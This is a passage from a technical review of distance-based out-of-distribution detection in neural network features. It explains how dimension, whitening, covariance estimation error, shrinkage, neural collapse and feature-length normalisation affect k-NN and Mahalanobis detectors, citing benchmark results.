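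At test time, SNN computes the k-NN score from the whole scaled feature vector without a mask, using the same 342 coordinates as the ordinary network. Retraining may have lowered the effective dimension of the features, but it also changed what they represent, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Even if the distance had used a quarter of the features, the term $(k/N)^{1/m}$ would have fallen only from 0.98 to 0.91.

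Ghosal and colleagues also trained networks with three kinds of dropout, which switches off some features or weights during training. The k-NN score did worse on these networks than on the ordinary one, with FPR95 between 51% and 69%. The gain from SNN was smaller for a ResNet-50, where FPR95 fell from 53.05% to 46.01%. One might expect a remedy for high dimension to help this network more, since it normally produces 2,048 features, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

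A direct test of the effect of dimension would keep the trained network fixed and vary only which features are used to compute the distance. The result would still depend on how much of the signal those features contain, as random projections of a Gaussian shift show.

### Newer neighbour-based scores

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improved a k-NN detector without retraining the network or removing any features. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The k-NN score did well on Textures, which they count as far-OOD, and less well on iNaturalist, which they count as near-OOD.

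They trace part of the problem to extreme values in the stored training features. In the feature they examined, training values far from the mean were closer on average to near-OOD inputs than to ID inputs. Their method sets a cut-off distance from each feature's mean so that a chosen share of the training values falls within it. Any value beyond that distance is moved back to the cut-off. On iNaturalist, this lowered the FPR95 of the k-NN score by 5.65 percentage points, and results on Textures stayed the same or improved slightly. The number of features did not change, so it did not make this part of the original error unavoidable.

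A k-NN score can also be misleading when the effective dimension varies within a dataset, because the same increase in neighbour distance corresponds to a larger drop in density where the dimension is higher. A distance 10% longer corresponds to a density 2.6 times lower where the local dimension is 10, but almost 14,000 times lower where it is 100. In *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024) estimate the local intrinsic dimension around a point from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by 4 where the local dimension is 2, and by 1,024 where it is 10.

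"Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection" proposes a score that compares a point's neighbour distance with those of its neighbours and corrects the comparison for local dimension. On more than 800 synthetic and real datasets, the score did better overall than the k-NN score and two other standard methods, none of which makes this correction. Its advantage was clearest where local dimension varied most within a dataset. These tests looked for unusual points within a dataset, so they do not establish how much the correction would help with the features of a trained classifier.

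## Mahalanobis distance on wide features

The Mahalanobis score whitens the features so that the training data vary equally in every direction. This makes small deviations visible in directions where the training data hardly vary, but it also adds the noise of all those directions to the score. The detector estimates the covariance matrix for whitening from a limited number of samples, and errors in the estimate weaken detection further.

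### The distance as a sum over directions

A covariance matrix has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_j$, and the variance of the data along $v_j$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. Let $a_j = v_j\cdot(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$ be the component along $v_j$ of an input's deviation from its class mean. The two squared distances are then

$$\text{Euclidean: } \sum_{j=1}^{d} a_j^2 \qquad\qquad \text{Mahalanobis: } \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{a_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

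For ID inputs, $a_j^2$ averages $\lambda_j$, so the directions with the largest eigenvalues dominate the Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distance divides each $a_j^2$ by $\lambda_j$, so every term averages 1. If only 100 of a layer's 2,048 directions are important, all 2,048 still contribute equally on average.

Suppose the data have variance 1 in those 100 directions and 0.01 in the other 1,948. The table gives the AUROC of each distance for two kinds of shift, assuming Gaussian features and a known covariance.

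| Shift of the outliers | Euclidean | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units, in the high-variance directions | 87% | 61% |
| 1 unit, in the low-variance directions | 52% | 86% |

In the first row, whitening brings in noise from the other 1,948 directions. In the second row, it turns a shift of 1 unit into a separation of 10. With Euclidean distance, noise from the high-variance directions hides that shift.

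### What whitening makes visible

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found outliers of the second kind in a real network. They used a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10, and SVHN house numbers as outliers. They split the Mahalanobis sum into one part for the nine directions with the largest eigenvalues, which carried about 70% of the variance, and another for the remaining 503. They call a sum over some of the directions a partial Mahalanobis distance.

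| Score | AUROC on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 93.92% |
| Partial Mahalanobis, directions 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Partial Mahalanobis, directions 1 to 9 | 88.09% |
| Euclidean | 89.33% |

The low-variance directions, which did as well on their own as the full score, are nearly useless for classification. Kamoi and Kobayashi ranked directions by the variance of the features as a whole, without subtracting class means. A classifier that used only the nine directions with the highest variance was right 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512. Nine can be enough because the means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions. A classifier that used only the other 503 was right 20.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, yet a Mahalanobis distance restricted to those 503 directions still had an AUROC of 93.94%.

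Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the score's strength does not come from measuring how confidently an input belongs to a class, even though Lee and colleagues derived it from a classifier with Gaussian classes. As further evidence, they ignored the classes and measured the distance to the overall mean, using the covariance of all the training features. This marginal Mahalanobis distance also had an AUROC of 93.92%.

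*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) includes a simulation that shows how low-variance directions can make outliers easier to detect. The ID data had 2,000 features of variance 1, and 1,000 of them had pairwise correlations of 0.5. The outliers had uncorrelated features and a shift of 8. Correlation concentrates much of the variance of the 1,000 features in a single direction and leaves a variance of only 0.5 in the other 999, where the outliers still have a variance of 1. With a known covariance, the difference in correlation adds about 999 to an outlier's squared Mahalanobis distance, compared with a standard deviation of 63 for ID inputs. It adds nothing to the average squared Euclidean distance, because the total variance is the same in both groups. In the simulation, the t-statistic for the difference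 between the two groups' Mahalanobis distances was 95 when neither group had correlated features, and 1,278 when only the ID data did.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found that whitening can also do harm, using CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as outliers. The paper plotted how much each direction contributed to the score. Outliers contributed clearly more than ID inputs on average in the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues. The two groups contributed about the same in the remaining directions, which made up a large part of the total. The full score had an AUROC of 74.98%.

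Their remedy subtracts the marginal distance. Write $M_c(x)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$, and $M_0(x)$ for the squared distance to the overall mean $\hat\mu_0$, measured with the covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$ of all the training features. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

$$s_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c\,\big[M_c(x) - M_0(x)\big]$$

The relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the nearest class minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. Up to a constant, it equals twice the log of the ratio of the single Gaussian's density to the nearest class's density. The two distances are nearly equal in any direction where all the classes have the same distribution, so they cancel there. Subtracting the second distance raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%.

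Ren and colleagues illustrate the idea with simulated Gaussian data in which the means of the ID classes and the outliers differed only in the first dimension. The plain distance had an AUROC of 83.13% because the other dimensions added only noise, while the relative distance had an AUROC of 100%.

Their results on real data depended on how the network had been trained. For networks trained from scratch, the relative distance raised AUROC by 1 to 16 percentage points. The next table covers networks pretrained on a large general dataset, before and after fine-tuning on the ID data. ViT and BiT are image networks, and BERT is a language model, in one case trained on DNA sequences. CLINC contains sentences sorted by what the user wants.

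| Network | Training data / outliers | Before: plain | Before: relative | After: plain | After: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 89.7% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| BiT | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 89.9% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| BERT | CLINC | 75.5% | 92.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| BERT | Genomics | 48.5% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 72.0% |

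The paper also lists BiT with CIFAR-100 as training data, but its figures are identical before and after fine-tuning, which suggests a copying error.

Fine-tuning removed most of the advantage of the relative distance, except on the genomics data. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning deletes the features that ID inputs and outliers share. In the Gaussian model, this can't be the whole explanation, because whitening gives every remaining direction a variance of 1, however little the network uses it. Fine-tuning more likely strengthens the signal. If it makes the members of a class more alike, an outlier at the same distance lies more standard deviations away. Once $r^2$ is many times $\sqrt{2d}$, removing noise hardly matters.

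On the genomics data, the plain distance also got worse with training. For a network trained from scratch, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 66% at 50,000 steps to 53% at 500,000, although the classifier's accuracy on new data rose. The relative distance's AUROC rose with the accuracy and then levelled off. With BERT, the plain distance reached an AUROC of 77.5% early in fine-tuning, higher than the relative distance's final 72.0%, but a user without outliers to test on would not know when to stop training.

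### Outliers that the subtraction hides

The relative distance ignores most directions completely when there are few classes. The covariance of all the training features is the sum of the shared within-class covariance and the covariance of the class means:

$$\hat\Sigma_0 = \hat\Sigma + \hat B$$

The means of $C$ classes span at most $C-1$ dimensions around the overall mean, so $\hat B$ is zero in all other directions. Now whiten the features with $\hat\Sigma$ and measure them from the overall mean. Let $w_\parallel$ be the part of the input's vector that lies in the span of the class means, $w_\perp$ the rest, $m_c$ the whitened mean of class $c$, and $B$ the whitened version of $\hat B$. The two distances are

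$$M_c = \lVert w_\parallel - m_c\rVert^2 + \lVert w_\perp\rVert^2, \qquad M_0 = w_\parallel^\top (I+B)^{-1} w_\parallel + \lVert w_\perp\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2$ cancels exactly. With 10 classes and 512 features, the relative distance therefore depends on at most nine directions, and a shift in the other 503 does not change it.

Suppose that the ten classes lie far apart and the covariance is known. For outliers shifted by 5 within the nine directions that separate the classes, the plain distance has an AUROC of about 71% and the relative distance close to 99%. For outliers shifted by 10 in the other directions, the plain distance has about 98% and the relative distance exactly 50%. In the simulated data that favoured the relative distance, the outliers were shifted in the dimension that separated the classes. The relative distance would have missed a shift in any other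 dimension.

In the SVHN experiment, directions that hardly help classification were enough to detect the house numbers. The marginal distance detected them as well as the class-based distance did, so the relative distance, which subtracts the marginal distance, risks losing this signal.

On standard benchmarks, however, the subtraction has hurt detection only a little. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the two scores on the OpenOOD test sets, using a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a vision transformer for ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

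| Training data | Near-OOD: plain | Near-OOD: relative | Far-OOD: plain | Far-OOD: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.9% | 80.2% | 69.3% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet | 79.0% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The relative distance did better even on the CIFAR far-OOD sets, so many of those outliers must also deviate in the directions that separate the classes. The small gain on ImageNet is consistent with the cancellation argument. With 1,000 classes and only 768 transformer features, the class means can differ in every direction, so no direction has to cancel.

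Linderman and colleagues also show that the relative distance suits outliers whose classes differ from the known ones in the same ways as the known ones differ from each other. A new breed of dog among other animals may fit this description, but images from a faulty camera may not. They use a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model that always gives some probability to an unseen class. For each new input, the model compares the density under the known classes with the density under a new class whose mean comes from a Gaussian distribution. In their CIFAR experiments, they gave that Gaussian the covariance of the known class means. A member of a new class then has the covariance $\hat B + \hat\Sigma = \hat\Sigma_0$, which is the covariance the relative distance uses for its Gaussian over all the training data. The two methods had almost identical AUROCs in these experiments.

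### Why unseen data look farther away

All the calculations so far in which whitening had a known covariance leave out the second problem, estimation. The squared distance of a training vector from its own class mean averages exactly $d$, whatever the data look like. With $\delta_i$ again the deviation of training vector $i$ from its class mean,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\delta_i = \operatorname{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma\big) = d$$

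New ID inputs lie farther away. In some directions the training sample happens to vary less than it should. The inverse covariance gives those directions too much weight, and new inputs vary in them as much as ever. For Gaussian data, the inverse of the sample covariance is too large by an average factor of

$$\frac{n}{n-d-1}$$

The factor is slightly larger if the class means come from the same data. With 2,048 features and 4,096 samples, it is about 2. The average squared distance is then 2,048 for training vectors and about 4,100 for new ID inputs, whose squared distances have a standard deviation of about 180. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training data would reject practically every new input, so the threshold has to be set on ID data that was not used in the fit.

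### How much detection suffers

A threshold from held-out data restores the false alarm rate but not the detection rate. To see what is lost, rescale the features by their true covariance, so that ID inputs follow a standard Gaussian. A perfect estimate would have all its eigenvalues equal to 1. The eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_j$ of the actual sample covariance spread out on both sides of 1, and the score weights each direction by $1/\hat\lambda_j$. Write $\gamma = d/n$. A lemma in Bai and Saranadasa (1996), in *Effect of High Dimension*, gives the averages of these weights and of their squares when $d$ and $n$ are both large:

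$$\frac1d\sum_j\frac{1}{\hat\lambda_j} \approx \frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \frac1d\sum_j\frac{1}{\hat\lambda_j^2} \approx \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

A shift of length $r$ raises the score by $r^2$ times the average weight, because the eigenvectors of the estimate point in random directions relative to the shift. The variance of the ID scores is $2d$ times the average squared weight. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

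$$\frac{r^2/(1-\gamma)}{\sqrt{2d/(1-\gamma)^3}} = \frac{r^2}{\sqrt{2d}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac dn}$$

The inflation of the distances partly cancels, but the separation is still multiplied by $\sqrt{1-d/n}$. The table shows the effect on a separation of 10 in 2,048 dimensions.

| Samples $n$ | Inflation of squared distance | Signal-to-noise ratio kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 100% | 86% |
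| 50,000 | 1.04 | 98% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 1.26 | 89% | 83% |
| 4,096 | 2.0 | 71% | 78% |
| 2,500 | 5.5 | 43% | 68% |
| 2,100 | 41 | 16% | 57% |

The loss from estimating the covariance is moderate until $n$ falls close to $d$. With twice as many samples as features, the detector works about as well as one with a perfect covariance in twice as many dimensions, and a 19% larger separation makes up for the difference. With fewer samples than features, the sample covariance has no inverse.

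The tumour study by Alom and colleagues has 832 samples and 500 features, for which the formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio 37% lower than if the covariance were known exactly.

Bai and Saranadasa derived the same factor for Hotelling's test, which uses a Mahalanobis distance to decide whether two samples have the same mean. They blame the spread of the eigenvalues. When all the true eigenvalues are equal, the ratio of the largest sample eigenvalue to the smallest approaches

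$$\left(\frac{1+\sqrt\gamma}{1-\sqrt\gamma}\right)^2$$

When features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the eigenvalues of the true covariance are all equal, but those of the sample covariance spread out. In high dimensions, the ratio of the largest to the smallest is about 1.5 with 100 samples per dimension, 3.7 with ten and 34 with two. Hotelling's test, which uses the Mahalanobis distance between two sample means, has to invert this matrix. "Effect of High Dimension: By an Example of a Two Sample Problem" proposes a test based on the Euclidean distance between the means instead. It needs no inverse, and so avoids the factor $\sqrt{1-d/n}$ that reduces the power of Hotelling's test with $d$ features and $n$ samples. It has more power than Hotelling's test when $d$ is close to $n$ and the true variances are not too uneven. If they are very uneven, the Euclidean distance misses shifts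 in the low-variance directions.

### Estimation error in a ResNet-101

Maciejewski and colleagues argue that estimation error makes near-OOD inputs undetectable. They simulated Gaussian data with 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 samples, to approximate ResNet-101's 2,048 features and CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class. New ID vectors lay well outside the training data and were hard to tell from outliers shifted by 8. These outliers stood out more with 50,000 samples, and outliers shifted by 32 were clearly visible even with 5,000.

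The simulation agrees closely with the formula above. The formula also shows that a shift of 8 is hard to detect in 2,000 dimensions mainly because squared distance is noisy, and that error in the estimated covariance is a smaller problem. When the number of samples rose tenfold, the t-statistic for the difference between outliers and new ID vectors rose from 39 to 154. Most of this increase comes from the larger number of test vectors, which multiplies the t-statistic by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, without making any single outlier easier to detect. The remaining increase is a factor of 1.25, close to the 1.26 that the formula predicts. The additional data raised AUROC only from about 71% to 75%, and a perfect covariance would give 76%.

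Estimation error did decide the result in another of their simulations, which had two classes with 1,000 training vectors each in 2,000 dimensions. With a covariance shared by both classes, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, as expected when $n$ is no larger than $d$. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours and needs no covariance matrix, stayed above 80%. With 10,000 vectors per class, the Mahalanobis score came close to the local outlier factor.

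They then tested four distances on real features from a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The diagonal version rescales each feature by its own variance and ignores correlations. The table gives AUROC.

| Network | Outliers | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared covariance | One covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | SVHN | 93.0% | 86.6% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
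| ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% |
| DenseNet-169 | SVHN | 75.2% | 85.9% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 69.8% | 65.7% | 69.4% |

No distance was best on every test set. On images of random noise, the full Mahalanobis scores were perfect and the others ranged from 94.6% to 100%. The Euclidean distance did best on both near-OOD sets, which is consistent with those outliers deviating mainly in high-variance directions.

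Estimation error does not explain the near-OOD results. For the ResNet-101, the shared covariance comes from 50,000 images and should keep 98% of the signal-to-noise ratio, while a covariance for a single class comes from 5,000 images and should keep only 77%. Yet the shared version did much worse on CIFAR-100. Comparing the distances of training and test images also suggests that estimation error matters little for the shared covariance. On the ResNet-101, the t-statistic for the difference between them averaged 40 with one covariance per class, but only 8.8 with the shared covariance and 8.9 with Euclidean distance. Euclidean distance does not require inverting a covariance, so a difference of that size probably arises because the network itself was trained on the training images. The shared covariance's weak score is more likely due to how it weights the directions, or to real differences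 between the covariances of the classes.

### Shrinking the eigenvalues

Shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors of the sample covariance but replaces each weight $1/\hat\lambda_j$ with a less extreme one, $f(\hat\lambda_j)$. If the true eigenvalues are all equal, the share of the signal-to-noise ratio that survives is

$$\frac{\text{average of } f(\hat\lambda_j)}{\sqrt{\text{average of } f(\hat\lambda_j)^2}}$$

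Setting $f(\hat\lambda) = 1/\hat\lambda$ gives $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ again. The share reaches 100% when all the weights are equal, which amounts to using the Euclidean distance. When the true eigenvalues differ, equal weights throw away real information, and the best choice lies in between. Linear shrinkage uses

$$f(\hat\lambda) = \frac{1}{a\hat\lambda + b}$$

with two positive constants, where $b$ keeps very small eigenvalues from receiving enormous weights. Nonlinear shrinkage allows a more flexible curve, which can follow a complicated pattern of eigenvalues.

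Some information is beyond the reach of shrinkage. Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, study data that vary in a few directions, with additional noise of variance 1 in every direction. If the signal has variance $\ell$ along one of these directions, the sample covariance reveals that direction only if $\ell > \sqrt\gamma$. Above this limit, the matching sample eigenvalue is close to

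$$1 + \ell + \gamma + \frac{\gamma}{\ell}$$

instead of the true $1+\ell$. With two samples per dimension and $\ell = 2$, it is 3.75 instead of 3, and the sample eigenvector points about 33° away from the true one. Shrinkage can correct the eigenvalue by solving the expression for $\ell$, but it leaves the eigenvector as it is. Below the limit, which is 0.71 in this example, the sample eigenvector is nearly perpendicular to the true direction, and no shrinkage recovers it. Gavish and colleagues prove that the corrected eigenvalues give the smallest worst-case error in the distance. Their distance counts only the signal directions, however, so it would miss outliers that deviate in the others.

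Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions*, choose the weights to maximise detection instead. They consider a single new input drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the reference data but possibly a different mean, and name OOD detection for deep classifiers as one application. Their method requires an assumption about the direction of the shift, such as that all directions are equally likely or that shifts tend to follow the high-variance directions of the reference data. The best weights differ between these two assumptions, and a single test input provides too little information about the direction to choose between them.

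In simulations with 200 dimensions and 300 samples, the method's advantage over other shrinkage methods grew as the true eigenvalues became more uneven. The researchers report up to 50% more detections than leading alternatives at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. They also tested the method on 182 signal strengths from a network of radio sensors in a laboratory, using them to detect when people were present. With 200 reference samples, the version that treats all directions as equally likely did worse than several competitors, while the version that assumes shifts in high-variance directions did about as well as the best of them. They have not tested the method on neural network features.

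A detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class can also shrink these matrices towards a shared one. Linderman and colleagues found that the covariances of ImageNet classes differ by more than chance, and estimated from the data how strongly to shrink them. On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class and 512 features, this gave a near-OOD AUROC of 90.6%, slightly above the 89.8% of the relative distance. It gave only 70.7% on ImageNet, where the model has about 1,300 images per class, 768 features and about 300 million covariance entries to estimate. A version that ignored correlations between features reached 80.6%, and one that also let all the variances of a class rise and fall together reached 81.0%, compared with 80.0% for the relative distance. Both classified ImageNet images less accurately, at about 76.5% instead of 80.4%.

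Shrinkage can also improve detection when there is almost no estimation error to correct. Li and colleagues found that detection improved as they shrank the covariance of ResNet-50 features toward the identity matrix. Their training set was ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million images, for 2,048 features. If they used all the images, estimation error reduced the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 0.1%. In that case, the improvement must have come from giving less weight to the low-variance directions, and a larger training set would not have produced it.

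## What network width and feature geometry do in practice

In most families of image networks, wider networks detect outliers better because the separation $r$ grows with the network. If $r$ stayed fixed, the Gaussian model would predict worse detection from wider networks. Detection depends less on width alone than on how a network spreads its training data over the available directions and whether outliers deviate in directions that the features still represent.

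### Wider members of the same family

Müller and Hein's benchmark of 44 ImageNet networks includes several families whose members share a design but differ in size. The table gives the FPR95 of the plain Mahalanobis score, averaged over five outlier sets, for four families pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The columns show the number of features.

| Family | 192 | 384 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,536 |
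|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (AugReg recipe) | 55.5% | 36.7% | 25.7% | 21.0% | – |
| DeiT3 | – | 50.2% | 39.8% | 34.9% | – |
| ConvNeXtV2 | – | – | 32.5% | 25.0% | 27.8% |
| SwinV2 | – | – | – | 41.6% | 41.8% |

The single-class Gaussian model gives a rough estimate of how much the separation $r$ grew in the ViT family. An FPR95 of 55.5% in 192 dimensions corresponds to an $r$ of about 5.4. With the same $r$ in 1,024 dimensions, FPR95 would be about 84%. The measured FPR95 in 1,024 dimensions was 21.0%, which corresponds to an $r$ of about 10.7. So $r$ roughly doubled, while by the $d^{1/4}$ rule, an increase of about 50% would have been enough to keep detection steady.

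These comparisons do not isolate width, since the larger networks are also deeper and classify more accurately. In the same benchmark, ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers all produce 2,048 features, yet their FPR95 falls with depth, from 49.5% to 45.9% to 44.4%.

### Effective and local dimension

The number of features is only an upper limit on the number of directions in which the data vary much. A common measure of the latter is the effective dimension of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, also called the participation ratio:

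$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)} = \frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Ten directions with equal variance give an effective dimension of 10. If one direction has a variance of 100 and the other nine have a variance of 1 each, the effective dimension is $109^2/10{,}009$, or about 1.2.

For Gaussian data, the squared Euclidean distance from the mean has expected value $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ and variance $2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, so its relative spread is $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$. Squared distances therefore concentrate only as much as they would in $d_{\text{eff}}$ dimensions of equal variance. In the earlier example with 2,048 features, where 100 directions have variance 1 and the rest 0.01, the effective dimension is about 142.

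Whitening raises the effective dimension within each class to the full $d$, so Euclidean and Mahalanobis detectors can work in very different effective dimensions even when they use the same feature vectors.

Local intrinsic dimension, which is based on how quickly neighbours accumulate as the radius grows, can be higher or lower than the effective dimension. Points on a circle have an effective dimension of 2 because they vary equally along two axes, but a local dimension of 1 because each point has neighbours only along the curve. The stretched Gaussian above has an effective dimension of 1.2, but its local dimension is 10 with enough data.

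### Neural collapse

Training also changes the geometry. When a classifier trains long past the point where it fits its training data, its last-layer features tend towards a simple arrangement called neural collapse. It has four parts, which *MahaVar* lists as follows:

1. The feature vectors of each class contract towards their class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart.
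3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The class means then form a simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. With ten classes, the angle between any two means is about 96°. A simplex of $C$ points needs $C-1$ dimensions, so a vision transformer with 768 features cannot form a complete one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. In a fully collapsed network with equally common classes, all the variance lies in the $C-1$ directions between the means, so the effective dimension of the training features is exactly $C-1$, however wide the layer is.

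Collapse affects both the signal and the noise. Suppose that ID features have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction around their class mean, and that outliers lie a distance $\Delta$ from it. The separation is

$$r = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

With 512 features and $r = 5$, squared distance has an AUROC of about 70%. If training halves $\sigma$ and leaves the outliers where they are, $r$ becomes 10 and AUROC rises to about 98%. If training also halves the outliers' spread and their distance from the class mean, $r$ stays at 5 and AUROC doesn't improve. The benefit of collapse therefore depends on how the network maps outliers.

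### Networks that only just fit their training data

Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues (2024) varied network width directly in *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In double descent, a model's test error first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit every training example.

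Their theory concerns a two-class linear classifier fitted by least squares to $n$ Gaussian training examples, using $p$ of the available features. They measure the squared difference between the classifier's output and that of an ideal classifier, which is confident on ID inputs and gives 0.5 for outliers. Up to constant factors, the expected error for $p \le n-2$ is

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1}\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma^2\big) + \omega^2$$

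Here $\sigma^2$ is now the noise in the training targets and $\omega^2$ is the squared length of the ideal weights on the features left out. With $n = 1{,}000$ training examples, the first fraction is about 1 for $p = 500$ features and 110 for $p = 990$. The expected error is infinite when $p$ is within one of $n$. For larger $p$, the fraction becomes $n/(p-n-1)$, which is about 1 for 2,000 features and 0.11 for 10,000, although another term grows.

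The proof treats the training targets as if the ideal classifier's weights had produced them, although the model generates them from different weights. Correcting this changes some terms, but the peak remains because the target noise alone is enough to cause it.

A simulation with 1,000 training examples matches the theory. The researchers passed the inputs through a layer of random features, varied its width from 2 to 10,000, and trained a linear classifier on top. At a width of 1,000, AUROC fell to about 50% because the classifier's outputs were extremely confident for both ID inputs and outliers.

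They then trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 at many widths, after randomly changing 20% of the training labels. Both accuracy and the detection scores based on the class outputs dipped near the interpolation threshold. For ResNet-18, this was at a width setting of 10, which gives about 80 final features. The standard ResNet-18 has a width setting of 64 and 512 final features. For the deeper ResNet-34, it was at a setting of 8.

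The table compares the best network below the threshold with the widest one, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers. The collapse measure is the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, so lower values mean more collapse. The softmax score uses the classifier's highest class probability. ViM combines the logits with the length of the feature vector's component outside the main directions of the training data.

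| Network | Collapse measure, narrow → wide | Softmax AUROC, narrow → wide | ViM AUROC, narrow → wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | 2.37 → 2.71 | 74.3% → 72.7% | 69.2% → 70.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.35 → 0.69 | 71.2% → 75.4% | 64.6% → 71.5% |
| Swin | 35.1 → 20.7 | 61.9% → 65.4% | 56.0% → 68.9% |
| ViT | 29.5 → 12.7 | 65.2% → 63.0% | 64.8% → 66.3% |

ResNet-18 and Swin improved with width under both scores. The plain convolutional network gained little or nothing, and the AUROC of its highest-logit score fell from 73% to 60% on photographs of scenes. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that width helps when it increases collapse. Four architectures are limited evidence for this, and the ViT results are mixed. In their appendix, they group it with the plain network as not benefiting reliably, but on the three outlier sets in their main comparison, it improved under every score except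 the softmax.

The dip near the threshold occurs because a network with just enough capacity to fit wrong labels distorts its predictions to do so. It has nothing to do with norm concentration. When the researchers left the labels unchanged, accuracy and detection levelled off near the threshold instead of dipping, and ResNet-18's best accuracy rose from 83.4% to 94.5%. They also found a similar double-descent pattern when they added layers at a fixed width, which doesn't change the number of final features.

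The Mahalanobis score, by contrast, usually had an AUROC close to or below 50% in the wide convolutional networks. A shifted Gaussian cannot produce a value below 50% in any number of dimensions, so high dimension alone does not explain this result. Ben Ammar and colleagues attribute it to the wrong training labels. A network that fits them places some images of each class among those of another. The detector groups the training images by their true labels, so its classes appear much wider than they are, mainly in the directions that separate one class from another. Whitening then gives those directions too little weight. The effect was much smaller in the transformers, which never fitted all the wrong labels.

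### The lengths of real feature vectors

Even with correct labels, the Mahalanobis score can suffer because feature lengths do not fit the Gaussian model, as in SwinV2-B. For a Gaussian class with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the lengths would cluster around

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

Müller and Hein simulated vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features. The simulated vectors had similar lengths, but the real feature vectors did not, and their average length also differed between classes.

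The researchers measured how much the spread differed between classes by comparing each class's variance along a random direction with the shared value, after whitening. The typical deviation was about 51% for SwinV2-B, but only about 22% for a vision transformer on which the Mahalanobis score works well.

In SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis score rose with the length of the feature vector for both ID inputs and outliers. Many outliers had short feature vectors, so the detector accepted them. Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling the outliers' feature vectors. Detection improved when they lengthened the vectors and worsened when they shortened them. This also explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept a plain black image, which activates the network only weakly and so produces a short vector. Outliers with short feature vectors resemble the outliers with a smaller spread in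 the Gaussian model.

Mahalanobis++ addresses this by scaling every feature vector to length 1, both before estimating the means and covariance and before scoring a test vector. The nearest-neighbour detector uses the same scaling.

This lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score across the 44 networks and five outlier sets from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B, it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. It fell most for a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, from 95.5% to 44.5%. That network alone accounts for more than one of the 7.6 points in the average improvement.

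Scaling also fixed most of the trouble with simple artificial images. The researchers tested 17 kinds and counted a failure when FPR95 was 10% or more. The plain score failed on 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a vision transformer trained on images and captions. After scaling, the score had no failures with any of the three networks.

Three networks, two vision transformers and a ResNet-50, did slightly worse after scaling. The transformers' feature lengths already fitted the Gaussian model, so there was little to correct.

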